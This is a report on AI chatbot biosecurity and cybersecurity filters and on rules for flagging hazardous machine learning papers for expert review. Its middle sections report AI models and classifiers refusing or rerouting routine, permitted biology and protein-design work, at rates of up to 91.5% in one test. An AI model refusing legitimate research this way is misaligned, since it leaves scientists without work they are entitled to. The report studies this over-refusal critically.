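AI companies already filter chatbot requests by subject. When someone asks about a virus or a software flaw, a filter determines whether the chatbot answers, and it sometimes blocks students and doctors as well as people planning harm. These filters are probably the largest current test of how well anyone can distinguish harmful biology and security work from legitimate work.

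### How the filters work

Companies mainly use refusal training and classifiers. In refusal training, developers show a model examples of requests to decline and requests to answer until it learns to decline dangerous ones. A classifier is a separate AI system that checks users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks anything it scores as too risky. In a brief on biological safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum warns that such filters may stop many harmless requests (false positives).

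Like security tools, security requests are hard to classify as legitimate or harmful. *Navigating Dual-Use*, by the AI security company Irregular, gives the example of a question about exploiting a memory error, which could come from a defender or an attacker.

The filters' mistakes are a better guide to how a domain trigger would perform than to how an expert reviewer would. A trigger acts before the expert reads anything, usually on a title and abstract, which may be no longer than a chatbot request. The expert should make fewer mistakes than a filter, which has seconds to act on one short request from a stranger, because the expert would have a whole study by named authors, days or weeks to read it, and the chance to ask questions.

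Wrongly blocking a chatbot request also does less harm than wrongly flagging a paper. The blocked user often gets an answer from a weaker model straight away, while the paper's author has to wait.

### Harmless questions

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built a set of test questions called BioTIER to measure both kinds of error: answering dangerous questions and refusing harmless ones. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe how 15 specialists with PhDs wrote 542 prompts in three classes:

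- 249 prompts about the most dangerous knowledge, which models should refuse to everyone
- 149 prompts about dual-use research, which models should refuse to the public but answer for verified researchers
- 144 prompts about harmless biology, which models should always answer

Ten of the harmless class's 24 themes are deliberately close to dangerous subjects, such as virology and bioweapons, but their prompts ask only for general or widely known information.

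The researchers ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and the others in this group answered between 86.3% and 89.4%. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a newer model, Beam, answered 97.2%, so it refused about four of the 144 harmless prompts.

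Most of the harmless prompts that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused were awkward, so both models would probably refuse a smaller share of everyday biology questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls over-refusal a "minority failure mode".

As with papers, false positives can far outnumber hazards even when a filter lets through 98% of harmless requests. If 10 of 10,000 biology requests were hazardous and the filter stopped all 10, about 1 in 21 of the requests it stopped would be hazardous. If it stopped harmless requests at Sonnet 4.6's rate, about 1 in 240 would be.

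Stricter safeguards don't always stop more harmless work. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused far more of the dangerous and dual-use prompts in July 2026 than in May, but the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points.

BioTIER can understate how often filters stop legitimate work. It tests models as an ordinary member of the public would use them, so it counts refusing a dual-use prompt as correct. This includes refusing a virologist without special access who asks about a standard laboratory method.

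### Research tasks

Models refuse far more often when someone asks them to do research. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published studies, along with the data files needed for the work. One task was to design small proteins that bind to a toxin from cobra venom, as a scientist developing an antivenom might. LatchBio, which built the benchmark with American Wetware, sells software to biologists, so it has a commercial interest in less blocking.

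Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The share of routine tasks refused ranged from 7% to 74% and was highest for Anthropic's Opus models. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the tasks before GPT-5.5 could start, and the model itself declined only 4%. The researchers think the filters mostly react to words such as "pathogen" instead of analysing the biology.

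The researchers did not choose the tasks to represent all of biology, and many contained the kind of wording that sets off a filter, so the rates for ordinary laboratory work are probably lower. However, about a tenth of all runs produced no usable result, and the researchers counted those as not blocked, which could make the reported rates too low.

Wintermute and colleagues also caution that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe and that a refusal is not always a mistake. A refusal does mean that the company is being stricter than the journals that published the work. That could be reasonable, since journals have rarely held back a paper over dual-use concerns, but it is hard to see what stopping 74% of such tasks would achieve when the methods are already in print.

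Asking a model to look for hazards made it more cautious. In one test, the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to judge whether each routine task should go ahead. OpenAI's filter again blocked 40% of the tasks, and the model rejected another 20%, which was about a third of those that reached it. An AI system that sorted flagged papers would do a similar task, and might send many harmless papers on to the experts.

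Another test used requests that were more clearly harmless. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence wrote 47 protein-design requests about human proteins, with no biosecurity warnings attached. One asked for a protein that would bind to EGFR, a common target for cancer drugs. Refusal rates for these requests across 19 models ranged from 0% to 91.5%.

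Several models appear in both this test and BioTIER:

| Model | Harmless biology questions refused | Harmless protein-design requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | about 2% or less | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 2% or less | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 2% or less | 3.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2–5% | 3.0% |

Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 answered nearly all of BioTIER's harmless questions, which were mostly short and conceptual, but refused most of the harmless design requests, which asked for a method. The comparison is rough because the two groups scored answers differently and may have reached the models through different services, but the gap is too large to ignore. Machine learning papers on biology are more like the design requests, so the higher refusal rates are probably the better guide to what a "bio" label would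 do.

Refusal rates also varied by task. Together, the four Anthropic models in the test refused 10.1% of the harmless requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of those to design an enzyme. The National Academies committee's assessment suggests that design generally carries more risk than prediction. But all of these requests concerned ordinary human proteins, so refusals depended on the type of task even when the target gave no cause for concern.

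### What Anthropic's own figures show

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that sent some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at the time that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

That average is a poor measure of how often the filter interrupts biologists. If 40 of every 1,000 sessions were about biology or security and the filter interrupted all of them, it would trigger in only 4% of all sessions.

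For the first weeks after launch, Fable 5's biology filter was in effect a "bio" label. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, because tests had shown that it could give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. A more precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer, and Anthropic did not want to withhold the model from everyone else until it was ready.

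Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In August it reported that, in its own tests, the update had cut biology "fallbacks", in which a weaker model takes over, by about 85%. Users could now get help with questions such as what a blood test result means.

If the new classifier still catches nearly everything the old one was right to catch, then about 85 of every 100 biology requests blocked at launch were ones Anthropic later considered safe to answer. The original label's precision was therefore about 15% at most. That figure counts every dual-use question from a working scientist as a correct block, so the share of blocked requests that came from people who meant harm was presumably far smaller.

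Anthropic has described the 85% figure in two ways, and the calculation depends on which is right. The August post applies it to all biology fallbacks, while *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, applies it to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If the September wording is right, the figure does not give the label's precision.

The update did little for professional biologists. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, now Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic advises on a help page against using Fable models for professional biology research or drug development. The company admits that this can stop valuable work, and gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

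Anthropic also loosened its cybersecurity filter in September, when it released Fable 5.1. It told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session. Some of that reduction came from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which the company had previously restricted. The model still may not write exploits for them. The 60% figure combines the effect of this rule change with any improvement in how well the filter recognises harmless requests.

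Dual-use requests to Fable 5.1, such as penetration testing, still go to an Opus model. In Fable 5.1's technical report, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking. It acknowledges that the filter will block some harmless uses and is more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

### Access for people the companies have checked

Irregular suggests options between answering everyone and answering nobody, such as answering but monitoring the user, or answering only people who have verified their identity. It recommends identity checks for questions about more advanced techniques, because undergraduate-level knowledge is easy to find elsewhere and most people who need expert help work for known organisations.

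Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Fable, for the public, and as Mythos, which has looser safeguards, for people and organisations it has vetted. Biologists apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program and security teams through its Cyber Verification Program. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it had enrolled the first biologists in partnership with the US government, and only a set of American organisations had access. It has since opened Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations and let security teams apply for advanced abilities on more of its models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

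Biologists lose a lot without this access. In Anthropic's tests, nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed bound to their targets, compared with 10–15% for typical protein design. Researchers sent to an Opus model can still get help, but not from the company's strongest model.

OpenAI has a similar scheme for biology, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI reviews each institution's safety and security controls and its planned work. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still refuse anything associated with weapons. The company concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers".

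These schemes suit established institutions best. A graduate student at a small university or an independent security researcher may find it hard to qualify, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that identity checks can shut out legitimate users who want to stay anonymous. Like export licences, these schemes depend on knowing who the recipient is, so a journal couldn't copy them directly.

### What researchers say

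Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer at American Wetware, described his daily experience of using frontier AI in May 2026 as "one of frustration", according to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*. Boyle helped create the benchmark, so he is not a neutral source, but the refusal rates make his complaint believable.

Weidener and colleagues report that, within a week, one company's model answered a routine prompt of theirs and another's refused it. They point out that a refusal is especially disruptive in automated research. If an AI agent has to predict a structure, design a sequence and test it in a simulation, a refusal at any step ends the project. In an earlier study they cite, three of six leading models refused every protein-design task.

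Fable 5 quickly drew a backlash from AI researchers for rerouting biology, chemistry and security questions, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

These accounts come from people with strong reasons to complain, and nobody seems to have surveyed biologists or security researchers more widely. So it is unclear how many projects the filters have stopped, or how many researchers switched to another company's model.

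### Has over-blocking fallen?

Over-blocking of everyday health and biology questions has probably fallen since June 2026. Most models already answered nearly all of BioTIER's harmless prompts, and Anthropic aimed its August update at this kind of question.

The record is much less encouraging for research. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) described the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 as "narrowly focused". Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each refused about 33% of the harmless protein-design requests in RefusalBench, but Opus 4.7 refused 77%. The older versions had already refused every request in the test that involved select agents or toxins, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on those and mostly just refused more harmless work.

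Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on BioTIER's harmless prompts. Anthropic then released Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked, and undid part of that over the summer. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for the version released in November, says the safeguards still send many biology and security requests to weaker models.

Over-blocking at Anthropic therefore seems to jump when the company releases a more capable model and fall as it refines the filter. Filtering more heavily at first is defensible, since a stronger model can do more damage if the filter misses something. But better filters don't steadily reduce the burden on researchers, because companies use some of the improvement to release models that need more filtering. No public test seems to have run the same research tasks on Fable 5 and its successors, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the June increase remains.

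Some newer models may rely less on alarming words when deciding what to refuse. LatchBio found that nearly all refusals by xAI's Grok 4.6 came from the model's own reasoning about the task. Grok helped with requests to neutralise a toxin but declined requests to redesign one, whereas a "bio" label would treat both kinds of request alike.

Anthropic could narrow its filter within two months because it could quickly test a new version against many requests. A conference that began with a broad "bio" label would see only one batch of papers a year, so each correction would have to wait for the next deadline. The conference could also learn from its false positives, but only if reviewers recorded which flagged papers were harmless.

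## Can a narrower trigger catch the hazardous papers without the rest?

A conference that adopted a "bio" label could learn from only one batch of papers a year, so it has good reason to look for a better rule first. Three hypothetical papers show how the main alternatives differ.

The first paper presents a general protein design model. A user names a target, and the model proposes proteins that should bind to it. The researchers tested the model on a human protein involved in inflammation and plan to release the code and trained model.

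The second paper presents a model that predicts which mutations would help a virus evade immunity from vaccines or past infections. Vaccine makers could use its predictions to prepare for the next variant, and someone else could use them to make a virus worse. The third presents a malware detector.

The broad labels would flag all three papers. Most biosecurity specialists would probably want to see the immune-escape paper but might disagree about the protein design paper. The malware detector almost certainly doesn't need a hazard review.

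### A domain plus a listed capability

The simplest way to narrow the trigger is to keep the label and add a second condition, as the two-part DURC test did for pathogens. A paper would go to review only if it was both about biology or security and described a model with a capability on a list of hazards. The biology list could use the seven DURC effects. The security list might include writing working exploits and hiding malware from detectors.

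This rule would not flag the malware detector. It would flag the immune-escape model only if the list covered predicting changes to an agent as well as making them, because the DURC effects describe what an experiment does to an agent, and a model that ranks mutations doesn't change any agent.

The protein design model is harder to classify. The paper uses it for a harmless purpose, but Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* that a model that can design antibodies against influenza could also help a virus bind more tightly to human cells. The rule would flag the paper only if it counts what readers could do with the model, as well as what was done in the paper.

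A narrower trigger could sort tools by type. The Frontier Model Forum concentrates on tools that help people design or optimise something biological, and mostly sets aside those for harmless classification, interpretation or quality control. A rule like that would clear the mammogram papers. But a rule that flagged only design tools would miss the most worrying of the three papers, because its immune-escape model is a prediction tool.

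### Capabilities of concern

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) propose judging a model by what it can do. They list "capabilities of concern", which are AI abilities that could help bring about each of the dangerous experimental outcomes in the US government's 2024 policy. For the outcome "alter the host range", for example, one such capability is designing genes that turn an animal pathogen into a human one. They meant the list for testing models before release, but a review office could adapt it for papers.

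The list does not depend on which pathogen is involved. Pannu and colleagues concede that pathogen lists are clear and easy to follow, and would keep using them to control access to physical organisms. But such lists adapt poorly to new technology and can make people feel safer than they are.

The immune-escape model closely fits the list, which includes designing virus variants that evade immunity. As of 2025, that was the only listed example that scientists had fully achieved and validated. The malware detector falls outside the list, which covers only biology.

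For the protein design model, the relevant entry is designing toxic proteins, and somebody would have to test whether the model can do it. A chatbot can be tested with questions, but a biological model needs computational tasks, and only laboratory work can confirm that a design functions. Making a toxin to test a model is dangerous, so the US government has asked for tests that use harmless substitutes. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that nobody can reliably predict from a protein's sequence whether it will be harmful, and that comparing designs with known pathogens misses new ones. If this is right, authors who had to declare their model's capabilities would often be guessing.

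A reviewer could avoid some of this guessing by checking only whether a paper could help someone cause a pandemic. Pannu and colleagues would test for pandemic capabilities first, because toxins don't spread from person to person. An earlier version of their paper, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), warned that testing for every possible biological harm would be "impossibly broad" and would sacrifice too much knowledge. A pandemic-only list would probably not flag the protein design model, but it would also miss a model built to design poisons.

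### What the model learned from

Hanke and colleagues propose a trigger that applies if developers can reasonably expect their model to have a capability of concern, or if they will train it on sensitive data about pathogens.

The second condition uses a scale from *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026). Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 includes the genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi. Level 4, the highest, includes measurements showing which changes make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily or evade immunity.

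Authors know what data they used, so a condition based on training data takes much less judgement than forecasting what a model will be able to do. There is also some evidence that the data matter. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi out of its training data, and the model did poorly on tasks about human viruses. When researchers trained it further on human viruses, it got better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

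The same experiment shows that a reader could undo the precaution after a paper passed review. Pannu and colleagues report that this happened to an earlier genome model within weeks of its release.

The data condition could also be very broad. A general protein design model may learn from a large public collection that includes viral proteins, and any of these at level 1 or above would trigger a review. Starting at level 3 instead would exempt that model, but it might also exempt an immune-escape model trained only on ordinary viral sequences. The capability condition should catch the immune-escape model, because its developers set out to predict immune escape. Hanke and colleagues cite EVEscape as a tool whose purpose was clear from the start, but they concede that the capabilities of a general biological model are less apparent in advance.

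They would also hold the review before anyone builds the model, ideally when a funder considers the grant. Reviewers can ask developers to leave out certain data only at that stage. An early review also spares authors from learning of an objection after a year's work. A conference could not do this because it first sees a project when the paper is finished.

### If a model can do this, then review it

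In April 2025 the National Academies brought together 250 people from universities, companies, government and publishing to discuss how to share in silico biology safely. Many favoured a tiered system that would examine high-risk work closely and let the rest through. Several suggested "if-then" commitments, which set out in advance what a model would have to do to trigger a particular response. These were individual views, as the workshop did not seek a consensus.

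One participant proposed that experts should review a paper before publication if its model can design a new pathogen with high fidelity. As worded, the rule would probably flag none of the three papers. A protein is not a pathogen, and a model that ranks mutations in an existing virus doesn't clearly design a new one. Even the phage genomes written with Evo are a doubtful case, because most of them failed and the rule doesn't define "high fidelity".

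A better-worded rule could catch more of the hazardous papers. According to the National Academies, Diane DiEuliis of the National Defense University suggested starting with the outcome to be prevented and the people who might cause it, then working backwards to the point where information becomes dangerous. Hanke and colleagues give an example that would suit the immune-escape model. Its developers could promise in advance that if tests showed it could predict successful variants of viruses it had not been trained on, they would release it only to approved users.

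The advantage of an if-then rule is that it triggers review for papers on stronger models without delaying papers on weaker models of the same kind. But someone has to test the models, and GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that designing a virus with a tool and then checking how harmful it is would probably be too dangerous and too expensive.

### Asking the authors

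A questionnaire leaves the first judgement to the people who know the paper best. The Netherlands Biosecurity Office already offers one for researchers who work with microbes. *Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) describes its 15 questions, which researchers answer with "yes", "no" or "unknown". Most are about the organism, such as whether the research might make it more transmissible. Others are about whether someone could misuse the knowledge and what harm might follow. Anyone who answers "yes" or "unknown" to any question should talk to a biosafety adviser.

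The immune-escape paper would require a "yes" or "unknown" answer to at least one question. The protein designers could answer "no" to nearly every question, but if asked whether others could misuse their technology, they might honestly have to answer "unknown", which would send them to the adviser. The questions do not fit a malware detector, so security research would need its own form.

The form's 15 questions give a harmless paper 15 chances to be flagged. If researchers answered "yes" or "unknown" to each question for 2% of harmless papers, and the answers were independent, the form would flag 26% of those papers. Flagging only 3% would require a rate of about 0.2% per question. In practice some papers would draw several of these answers, which would lower the total, but a form with three or four well-chosen questions should still flag fewer harmless papers. At the National Academies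 workshop, Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos suggested three considerations that could serve as a start: whether the work enables something harmful, whether a non-specialist could exploit or enhance the model, and whether it could inform or inspire an attacker.

Filling in a form may not change how authors see their work. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) had students rate the risk of several projects before and after answering questions based on US government guidance. On average, their ratings did not change. A questionnaire would still give the review office a record of what the authors had claimed.

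| Rule | Protein design model | Immune-escape model | Malware detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bio" or "cyber" label | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Domain plus listed capability | Cleared, if only the authors' own use counts | Flagged, if the list covers prediction | Cleared |
| Capabilities of concern | Depends on tests | Flagged | Not covered |
| Expected capability or sensitive data | Flagged if trained on viral proteins | Flagged | Not covered |
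| If-then rule, as worded | Cleared | Probably cleared | Cleared |
| Dual-Use Quickscan | Flagged if the authors answer "unknown" | Flagged | Not covered |

### What a second stage would save

A review office could use any of these rules as a second stage, after the label and before expert review. In the invented example, the "bio" label flags 1,000 papers, five of them hazardous. Suppose the second stage has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. On average, it would send the experts 4.5 of the five hazardous papers (5 × 0.9) and about 30 of the 995 harmless ones (995 × 0.03).

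The experts then read about 34 papers instead of 1,000, and roughly 1 in 8 is hazardous instead of 1 in 200. At six hours a paper, they need about 200 hours instead of 6,000. But the second stage misses one hazardous paper in ten, or about one every two years.

The 200 hours don't include the second stage. If a staff member spent ten minutes applying the rule to each of the 1,000 papers, that would add 167 hours. A questionnaire would shift most of this work to the authors.

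Nobody seems to have measured the sensitivity or specificity of any of these rules on machine learning papers, so the 90% and 97% are only illustrations. The saving depends mainly on specificity. If specificity were 90% instead of 97%, the experts would review about 104 papers, which would take about 620 hours.

Sensitivity barely affects the workload. If it fell to 60%, the experts would get about 33 papers instead of 34, but the second stage would miss two hazardous papers a year instead of one every two years. The office wouldn't notice the extra misses from its workload, which is another reason to spot-check the cleared papers.

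### The case for broad labels

Authors can apply a broad label without judging whether their own work is dangerous. Every narrower rule depends on someone recognising a danger, often an author who wants to publish. Hanke and colleagues concede that lead scientists might not flag a model if they expected a review to cost them money or future grants. Honest authors can miss a danger too. Sean Ekins, whose company did the 2022 work on toxic molecules, told the National Academies workshop that he had never been trained in dual-use research and that, as the company's owner, he was his own oversight. He might well have answered "no" on a questionnaire, but he would have known that his paper was about toxic chemicals.

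A broad label is also hard to dispute, because people seldom disagree widely about whether a paper is about biology. But an author can argue at length about whether a capability is "reasonably anticipated", and will probably find an expert who agrees. When Greene and colleagues asked experienced reviewers what share of current synthetic biology could be DURC, the answers ranged from 3% to 100%.

The strongest argument for a broad label is that it can catch a hazard nobody has thought of. A list can include only dangers its writers foresaw, and biology keeps producing new ones. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* describes a growing consensus that cheap DNA synthesis, automated laboratories and computational design have undermined the assumptions behind lists. A "bio" label would at least put the first paper on a new kind of hazard in front of an expert, whereas a list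 of capabilities might let it through.

Computer security has the same problem. Nandi Leslie of RTX, an aerospace and defence company, told the workshop that many defences check for "signatures", the known marks of earlier attacks, and so miss new kinds of attack. Anomaly detection flags anything unusual and can catch new attacks, but it produces many false alarms, which she said is partly why the field still favours signatures. But a security team gets alerts all day, while a review office might get 20 papers a week and could tolerate a higher share of false alarms.

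### What the extra papers cost

In the invented example, the broad label finds one more hazardous paper every two years than the two-stage rule does, but it requires about 5,800 more hours of expert reading a year. That is 11,600 hours for each extra hazardous paper, or about $1.2 million at $100 an hour.

The extra reading could be well worth it. If publishing a hazardous paper had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an outbreak that cost $100 billion, the expected harm would be $10 million. Someone who thinks pandemics are the main danger could reasonably decide that the time saved by the 200-hour version doesn't justify the risk of missing such a paper.

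The burden on authors is harder to dismiss. For each extra hazardous paper it found, the broad label would send about 1,930 more harmless papers to the experts. If each review held a paper up for two weeks, those papers would be delayed by a total of 74 years. Some researchers would leave biology to avoid the wait, and some of the work they dropped might have helped to stop an outbreak. Hanke and colleagues add that slow or inconsistent mandatory reviews could push development towards places with weaker oversight.

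The comparison also depends on experts recognising all five hazards when they read 1,000 papers. If they grew less careful and missed one in ten, they would find 4.5 a year. The broad label would then have no advantage, because alert readers of the 34 papers would find just as many. An unlisted hazard is especially easy to miss, because the label only flags the paper for review, and the reader must notice a danger that nobody has described before.

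A broad label is not much harder to avoid, either, since authors can still reword their abstracts.

The case for the broad label is strongest when the narrower rule is likely to miss many hazardous papers. The choice depends on the sensitivity of the second stage, which nobody has measured. If it were 60%, dropping that stage would catch two more hazardous papers a year, at about 2,900 hours each.

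### Hazards that carry no label

Both the broad labels and the narrower rules would miss some hazardous papers. An example would be a paper on training AI agents to learn unfamiliar software from its manual, plan a long task and correct their own mistakes, with tests on spreadsheets and travel bookings. The same training might help an agent run a protein design tool or break into a network, but nothing in the paper is about biology or security.

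An immune-escape model that only specialists can operate becomes more dangerous once a general AI agent can run it for anyone. Reviewers could restrict the paper on the immune-escape model and still miss the agent paper that made the model easy to use. RAND has studied part of this pathway, testing how well seven leading AI agents chose the right biological tool for a task and examining how they handled the immune-escape model EVEscape and the protein model ESM3.

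Participants at the National Academies workshop compared general-purpose tools to a 3D printer, which can make a gun although nobody designed it for that. They warned that a tool's stated use may not reveal its risk.

A second stage cannot recover hazardous papers that the label misses. If five of the 9,000 papers outside biology were also hazardous, the "bio" label would catch only five of the ten hazardous papers, and the second stage would forward 4.5 of those on average. The combined sensitivity would be 45% rather than 90%.

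One remedy is to apply a capability rule to every paper, whatever its subject. At the same sensitivity and specificity, this would add about 270 harmless papers and 4.5 hazardous ones to the review, so about 1 in 61 of the added papers would be hazardous. The experts would need about 1,650 more hours to read them, which is still far less than the "bio" label alone would require.

The rule would be hard to apply. The team behind the agent paper may not know how its method affects biological or hacking ability, and most academic groups couldn't test it. Nearly every general improvement in AI also helps a little with biology and programming, so the rule would need a threshold. Hanke and colleagues point out that general-purpose models acquire dangerous abilities without anyone intending it, which is why developers rely on testing those models after training. For this kind of hazard, a company's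 tests of a finished model are probably more informative than a reviewer's reading of the paper, but they come too late to stop the method from spreading if the paper is already public.

### Who decides the borderline cases?

Journal editors usually decide borderline cases after consulting several experts. Valda Vinson of *Science* told the National Academies workshop that journals "don't really have a good general solution". In one earlier case described at the workshop, an editor at *Science* consulted experts, including federal law enforcement, and then limited what a paper revealed about gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. In another, an editor at *Nature* considered a paper on making opiates in yeast and chose not to limit it.

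Experts may disagree even when they have the same information. Greene and colleagues gave 18 experienced reviewers descriptions of up to four student projects, chosen because earlier experts had found them worrying. On a five-point scale of risk, the ratings for two of the projects covered four of the five points. Two experts who assessed the same project agreed on only about five of eight possible safety measures. The experts' ratings varied as much as the students'.

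One project used insects to spread bacteria-killing viruses among crops. Eight experts considered whether to stop it, and two would have done so. If a quarter of all reviewers would stop it, a randomly chosen committee of five would have a 24% chance of including none of them. The same project could therefore pass at one university and face serious opposition at another.

Reviewers may disagree less in real reviews than they did in the study, where they worked alone, could not question the students, and judged projects that were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous. But a narrow trigger would send experts that same kind of unclear case.

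Greene and colleagues suggest that committee members write down their views before discussing a project, so that the first or most senior speaker doesn't sway the rest. Hanke and colleagues propose having at least two people review each case independently and keeping an anonymous register of past decisions. A committee that received the immune-escape paper could use the register to see how others had treated similar models.

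Bloomfield and colleagues propose an independent board, with experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics, to write rules that leave little room for local judgement. They don't think scientists or their funders should have the final say. Authors would classify their own data first, a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and authors could appeal. The plan covers pathogen data and would require an act of Congress, but a group of conferences could copy the deadline and the appeal.

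For some papers, reviewers may not have to decide how dangerous a model is. Feldman and colleagues propose checking the model's users instead. A university would vouch for a researcher, and the organisation hosting the model would watch for designs that didn't match the researcher's stated purpose. Someone developing a flu vaccine could generate proteins that resemble a virus's, but someone who claimed to study mitochondria would have to explain why they needed them. The protein designers could then publish their paper and offer the model through such a service. This wouldn't help if the paper included enough detail for readers to build the model themselves.

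### Keeping the list current

A list of capabilities starts to go out of date as soon as someone writes it. Pannu and colleagues published theirs in May 2025, and the preprint on the phage genomes generated with Evo appeared that September. Whoever maintains the list would need to add new capabilities and revise the thresholds for old ones as ordinary tools improve to match them.

GovAI suggests that governments regularly survey the scientific literature for evidence that existing tools have dangerous capabilities. This is slower than testing the tools but much safer. RAND plans a successor to its risk index that would do something similar almost continuously. It also plans a calculator that lets developers estimate the risk of their own tools, which could help authors fill in a questionnaire.

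Entries also have to come off the list, sometimes quickly. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because sharing the data quickly could save lives. An immune-escape model for that pathogen might deserve the same exemption. A conference could give every entry an expiry date, so that someone would have to justify keeping the entry on the list.

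### Does a precise list help attackers?

A general list probably tells attackers very little. The US government has published its list of dangerous effects since 2012, and Pannu and colleagues published their capabilities of concern in an open journal. Anyone planning to use a virus as a weapon already knows that evading immunity would help.

The more detailed a trigger is, the more it can help an attacker. To make their rules objective, Bloomfield and colleagues would specify the virus families, types of data and quantities that count. Authors could apply such rules in minutes, but attackers could also use them to identify the data that experts consider most useful. A ranked list of the most dangerous tools would be worse, because many of those tools are free to download. RAND intends to publish only summaries from its new index and to keep the detailed assessments for trusted government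 users.

If the rule for flagging papers is secret, authors can't follow it and outsiders can't check whether it is too broad. Secrecy can also draw attention to what it is meant to hide. Steinn Sigurðsson of arXiv told the National Academies workshop that removing a published paper can have this effect, so it may sometimes be safer to leave it up.

A review office could publish the general capabilities and a few harmless examples, and show the exact thresholds only to its reviewers. Authors would then submit some papers that fall below the thresholds, which would lower the trigger's specificity. In the invented example, if specificity fell from 97% to 95%, the experts would read about 20 more papers a year. That seems like a small amount of extra work to avoid publishing a guide to the most useful data, but nobody appears to have studied whether attackers read such lists.
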